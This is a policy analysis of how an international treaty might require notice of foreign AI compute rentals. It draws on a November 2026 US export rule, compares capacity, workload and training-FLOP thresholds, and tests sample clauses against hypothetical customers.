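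Two US measures come closer to a notice. The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if they file monthly reports. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 included a licence exception that required companies to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Both measures concern shipments, but they show that officials have found it practical to base a reporting duty on quantities of chips.

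### How much computing power the threshold allows

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip;
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 758 chips.

The H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. As an independent check, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 TPP per chip.

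At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a year, just below the EU's threshold for its most closely regulated class of models.

| Amount of compute | TPP | H100s | Training FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice level in the 2025 licence exception | 3.2 million | 202 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
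| Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan | About 590 million | 37,500 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

Tencent's rental is about 50 times the threshold. A customer that stayed just under the threshold would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training compute and more than ten to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so pretraining near the frontier would be difficult without exceeding it.

It leaves more room for serving. On the earlier assumptions for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 758 H100s could run about 1,200 to 7,500 agents, depending mostly on how much text each one has to keep in memory. A well-organised hacking group or a small research lab could do a lot with that many agents.

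TPP also undercounts chips that suit inference, such as Nvidia's H20. The H20 does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370. If a treaty counted every AI chip by TPP, a customer could rent more than 5,000 H20s before reaching the limit of 12,000,000. A treaty meant to cover inference would need a second measure, such as total memory bandwidth (how fast the chips can read their memory), and would need to require notice when a customer passes either limit.

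A threshold in TPP also measures speed, not duration, so a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds 12,000,000 while one who rents 750 for five years does not. A treaty could exempt short rentals, but the time limit would have to be very short, because 10,000 agents needed only 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Adding up linked data centres

A company could avoid a per-building threshold by spreading its chips over several buildings. The November rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

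Suppose an operator has two sites, each with 500 H100s for Chinese customers, and its software sends jobs to whichever site is less busy. This links the sites, so the operator is providing 1,000 H100s and its suppliers need a licence. If the sites ran separately, each would be under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider whether to keep the compute for customers from the listed countries separate, which may be an early sign of how the industry will adapt.

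This test depends on how the buildings work together, not on who rents them. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000, but apparently none of the ten data centres would be over the threshold, even though the company's own software could divide requests among them. It is also arguable whether sites used for reinforcement learning form a "unified whole" if they share only weight changes through cloud storage, as Cursor's did.

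A capacity threshold for each data centre therefore covers large pretraining runs, which normally need their chips in one place, but can miss inference, which can be split into groups of 700 chips, perhaps unintentionally. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news item about an article by the research firm of that name, reports that Chinese labs may now train at home and run inference abroad. If they do, states will learn little about China's use of foreign compute from a treaty that covers only training, and not much more from one that counts each building separately.

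The rule's wording also leaves some doubt about whose capacity counts. BIS refers in one passage to significant computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, and in another to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their total exceeds the threshold, but each is far below it. For a treaty, counting by customer makes more sense, since the aim is to learn who holds a large amount of compute. Counting by building is easier, though, because each operator needs only its own records.

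### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which BIS explains by example as "such as those used by online retailers and social media companies". These systems predict things like which product a shopper will buy or which video a user will watch. BIS says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security. Chinese retailers and social media companies need many chips for this work, most of which has little or no strategic value.

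So the exemption addresses a valid complaint that capacity triggers produce too many reports about computing used for shopping. But it also brings back the need to know what the chips are used for. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and has also trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie. A data centre with ByteDance as a customer would have to find out which of the two it was hosting, and keep checking.

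The hardware may not help much in telling recommender systems from language models. Older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up stored numbers for each user and product, which makes them fairly distinctive, but newer ones increasingly use the same basic design as language models. The studies of workload classification concentrated on other kinds of work, so it isn't clear how often a classifier would confuse the two.

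Someone adapting the exemption for a treaty would also have to decide whether it covers training a recommender system as well as running one, and how to treat mixed rentals. If a customer uses 10,000 chips for recommendations and 700 for a language model, the total is far above the threshold but the part that isn't exempt is below it. The customer could then move a few hundred chips from one job to the other without any change to its bill.

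BIS's reason for the exemption is also questionable, because "commercial" describes who runs a system and why, which is a poor guide to what the system could do. The bureau lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social media company's recommender system decides which posts people see. BIS may still be right that renting chips for such a system is harmless, since a company that wanted to spread propaganda could do so with chips it already has.

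### Early objections to the rule

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the method of adding up data centres as key issues for companies to raise. They also call some of BIS's statements about older rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable", since operators had long understood such rentals to be lawful.

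Other criticism is about how the administration made the rule. BIS normally drafts export rules, but this time the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end. This suggests that the officials who must apply the rule were not keen on it, which might matter for enforcement, but it has no bearing on whether 12,000,000 TPP is a sensible number.

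Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. The licence requirement presumably caused much of this, and a duty only to report would probably have a much smaller effect. A reporting duty might still put off customers who don't want a foreign government to know how many chips they rent.

### A draft treaty that limits training and allows inference

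Scher and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and require monitoring of smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

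Drawing the line here fits the draft's purpose, which is to stop anyone from building much more capable models. Running an old model doesn't build a new one, at least not directly. A compute notice has a different purpose, so the draft is weak evidence that a notice should leave out inference.

The two sets of thresholds are poorly aligned. A customer with 758 H100s, just few enough to avoid the US licence requirement, would break the draft treaty's limit on training in under six weeks. A chatbot company with 20,000 chips would need no permission under the draft treaty but is far over the US threshold.

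The separate limit for post-training is also ten times lower than the limit for ordinary training, which gives developers a reason to mislabel jobs. The large reinforcement-learning run in the earlier example takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the post-training limit. If the developer could pass it off as an ordinary training run, it would be legal, though monitored. Inspectors would also have to decide which limit applies to work like Cursor's "continued pretraining".

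A ban on training that allows inference depends on telling the two apart in every large data centre. Several verification proposals rely on the same distinction. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of 128 chips with outside connections too slow for pretraining, so that inspectors could approve a building for inference without watching each job. Baker and colleagues' first task for verification is to confirm that declared uses are true, which would include checking a claim that chips only run finished models. Both could work reasonably well against pretraining, but a data centre that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning would probably pass both checks.

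Under a ban, one missed run could defeat the purpose of the treaty, so its supporters have good reason to accept intrusive inspections. A notification duty can avoid most of the difficulty of detecting runs by applying whether or not a prohibited run takes place.

### Four sample clauses

In these clauses, the host state is the country where the chips are, and a foreign customer is one whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in another country. A customer "gains the use" of chips if it rents them, reserves them for its requests to a model, or pays for an open-weight model that runs on them. Ordinary access to a closed model doesn't count.

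- Workload clause: "Before supplying AI compute to a foreign customer, a provider shall ask whether the customer will use it to train an AI model. If the answer is yes, the host state shall notify the other parties before access begins."
- Operations clause: "The host state shall notify the other parties within 30 days after a foreign customer has used more than 10²³ FLOP on its territory to train an AI model, at any stage, including the generation of training data."
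- Capacity clause: "The host state shall notify the other parties before a foreign customer gains the use of more than 12,000,000 TPP on its territory, for any purpose. Companies with the same ultimate parent count as one customer."
- Exemption clause: "The capacity clause applies, except to chips that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system or a chatbot open to the public. The customer shall declare the exempt use to the provider."

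The operations clause sets its threshold at 10²³ FLOP because it counts all stages together, and a threshold of 10²⁴ would miss most post-training. The exemption clause adds chatbots to the US exemption. If it exempted only recommender systems, it would give the same result as the capacity clause for every customer below.

### Five customers

The pretraining laboratory rents 1,000 H100s in one data centre for 90 days. The reinforcement-learning customer rents 250 in each of four countries for 23 days. It uses them only to generate attempts, and it updates the weights on its own chips at home. The chatbot company has 20,000 chips running an open-weight model. The research group rents 6,000 chips for 88 hours to run 10,000 agents on its own model. The API user buys a trillion tokens a year from a closed model with 50 billion active parameters.

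The last row of the table shows the burden on the provider from the previous section's example, assuming all 10,000 of its rentals are to foreign customers. Of these, 100 involve training, 500 are large, and 60 are both. The row is also based on the assumptions that 200 of the large rentals qualify for an exemption and that the operations clause covers roughly the 60 large training rentals.

| Customer | Workload clause | Operations clause | Capacity clause | Exemption clause |
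|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining laboratory | Notice, if honest | Notice, but late | Notice | Notice |
| Reinforcement learning in four countries | Doubtful | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Chatbot company | No notice | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| Research group with 10,000 agents | No notice | No notice | Notice | Notice, if honest |
| Heavy API user | No notice | No notice | No notice | No notice |
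| Burden on the provider | About 100 notices, after asking 10,000 customers | About 60 notices, after measuring training in every rental that might qualify | 500 notices | 300 notices and 200 exemption claims to check |

Every clause can produce a notice about the pretraining laboratory, the customer that most existing proposals were meant to cover. The laboratory passes 10²³ FLOP on the third day, but the operations clause doesn't require a notice for another 30 days, by which time more than a third of the run is over. A shorter deadline would help, though the provider would still need to know that the job was training.

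To the provider, the chatbot company and the research group are both customers with thousands of chips running a finished model. The capacity clause covers both and doesn't distinguish them, so the other states would have to ask what the chips are for. The exemption clause excludes the chatbot company, which saves one notice but also removes the largest holder of compute among the five from the record. The research group could avoid the notice too by describing its agents as a public chatbot, and its job, which lasts less than four days, would probably be finished before anybody checked.

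The exemptions save little work. The provider sends 200 fewer notices, but it has to collect and check 200 declarations, and a capacity notice takes little more than copying a line from a bill. Listed exemptions may still be worth having to protect commercial secrets.

The API user's trillion tokens take about 10²³ FLOP, or about what 32 H100s do in a year at 10 percent of peak speed. Even if ordinary access to closed models counted, this customer would have to buy more than 20 times as many tokens to reach 12,000,000 TPP. The capacity clause leaves this customer out because it uses little compute. States worried about what such a customer might do with the model would need the separate duty on model access.

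Missing the reinforcement-learning customer is more serious. The customer holds 1,000 chips, more than the threshold, but only 250 are in each host state. The operations clause also misses it, because each state hosts only 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the amount that requires notice. Under the workload clause, the customer could truthfully say that it was training a model or that it was running one.

### Catching customers that split their orders

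The records of smaller rentals suggested earlier would include this customer if the threshold were, say, the 3,200,000 TPP in the 2025 licence exception. The customer's 250 chips in each country come to nearly 4,000,000 TPP, so all four host states would have a record under the same parent company's name. An agency that pooled the records would find a total of almost 16,000,000 TPP and could issue the notice itself.

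A customer that knew the limit could stay just under it by renting 200 chips in each of five countries instead, and inference would run almost as well. The research group could do the same, but it would need 30 such rentals for its 6,000 chips, and that many contracts are harder to arrange unnoticed. Pooling the records would therefore catch careless customers and make large evasions harder, but it wouldn't stop a patient intelligence service with enough shell companies.

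Alternatively, the customer's home state could report its companies' total rentals abroad. This would require no work from providers, and the total would cover rentals in every country. But the home state is often the one the others are worried about, so its figures would be more useful for comparison with the host states' records than as a replacement for them.

### Updating a notice when the use changes

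The November rule can require a licence even after the chips have been shipped. If a data centre later starts to provide significant computing power to companies from the listed countries, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

A treaty can use the same idea, but which changes require an update depends on the trigger. Under the capacity clause, an update is due when the customer rents more chips, another company buys the customer, or the contract ends, all of which the provider already records. No update is due when a customer loads a better model or switches from translation to research, because its capacity hasn't changed. States would lose some information this way, but they would avoid a stream of updates that nobody could verify.

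Many cloud customers add chips in the morning and release them at night. Providers could report each customer in a broad band, such as 12 to 50 million, 50 to 250 million or more than 250 million TPP, based on the most chips available to the customer at any time in the month. They would then need to update a notice only when the customer moved to another band. The chatbot company's 20,000 H100s come to about 316 million TPP, so it would stay in the top band unless its monthly peak fell by more than a fifth.

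Updates are much harder under a workload clause. Some developers switch the same chips between inference and training many times a day, so a duty to report each change would be impractical. A duty to report only lasting changes would miss short jobs, which can be large. If the chatbot company used a quarter of its chips for training for one week, at 40 percent of peak speed, it would do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run, and the chatbot's users might notice only slightly slower responses.

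An exemption should therefore end before the use changes. The duty to report the change has to fall first on the customer, because only the customer knows its plans. The provider could have a duty, modelled on the US "knowledge" test, to report a change that it knows about or that its own records indicate is highly probable. It would then not be at fault for every lie a customer told, but it couldn't ignore records showing that a customer's supposedly public chatbot had no public users.

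States also need a way to tell whether an open notice is still accurate or has been forgotten. Providers could confirm each one once a year, which takes little time if they copy the figures from current contracts.

Rentals that began before the treaty need their own provision. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a treaty covered only new contracts, a deal signed the week before it took effect could stay out of the register for years. The host states should declare all existing rentals above the threshold within a fixed period. 90 days seems enough, because the figures are already on the providers' bills.
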